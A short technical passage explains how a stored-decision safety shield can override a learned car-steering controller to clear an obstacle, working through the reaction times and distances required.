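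For the obstacle in mid-road, a shield can be much simpler. Suppose that measurements are accurate to 5 centimetres and the car can move sideways at up to 2 metres per second. If the car is still in front of the obstacle when 0.525 seconds remain, the shield chooses the side indicated by the latest reading, stores it and steers there at full lateral speed. Even if the reading is on the wrong side, the car has at most 1.05 metres to cover, which takes 0.525 seconds. The model network with a band half-width of 0.5 metres fails from 1 in 16 starting positions on its own, but with this shield it would fail from none. If the shield did not store the side, a later reading could reverse its choice and leave too little time to clear the obstacle.

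In a real car, the shield has to override the controller earlier. If sideways acceleration is limited to 4 metres per second squared, a car with no initial sideways speed needs 0.72 seconds to move the 1.05 metres. With a steering delay of 0.2 seconds, the shield has to act at least 0.92 seconds before the car reaches the obstacle, which is about 9 metres away at 10 metres per second.
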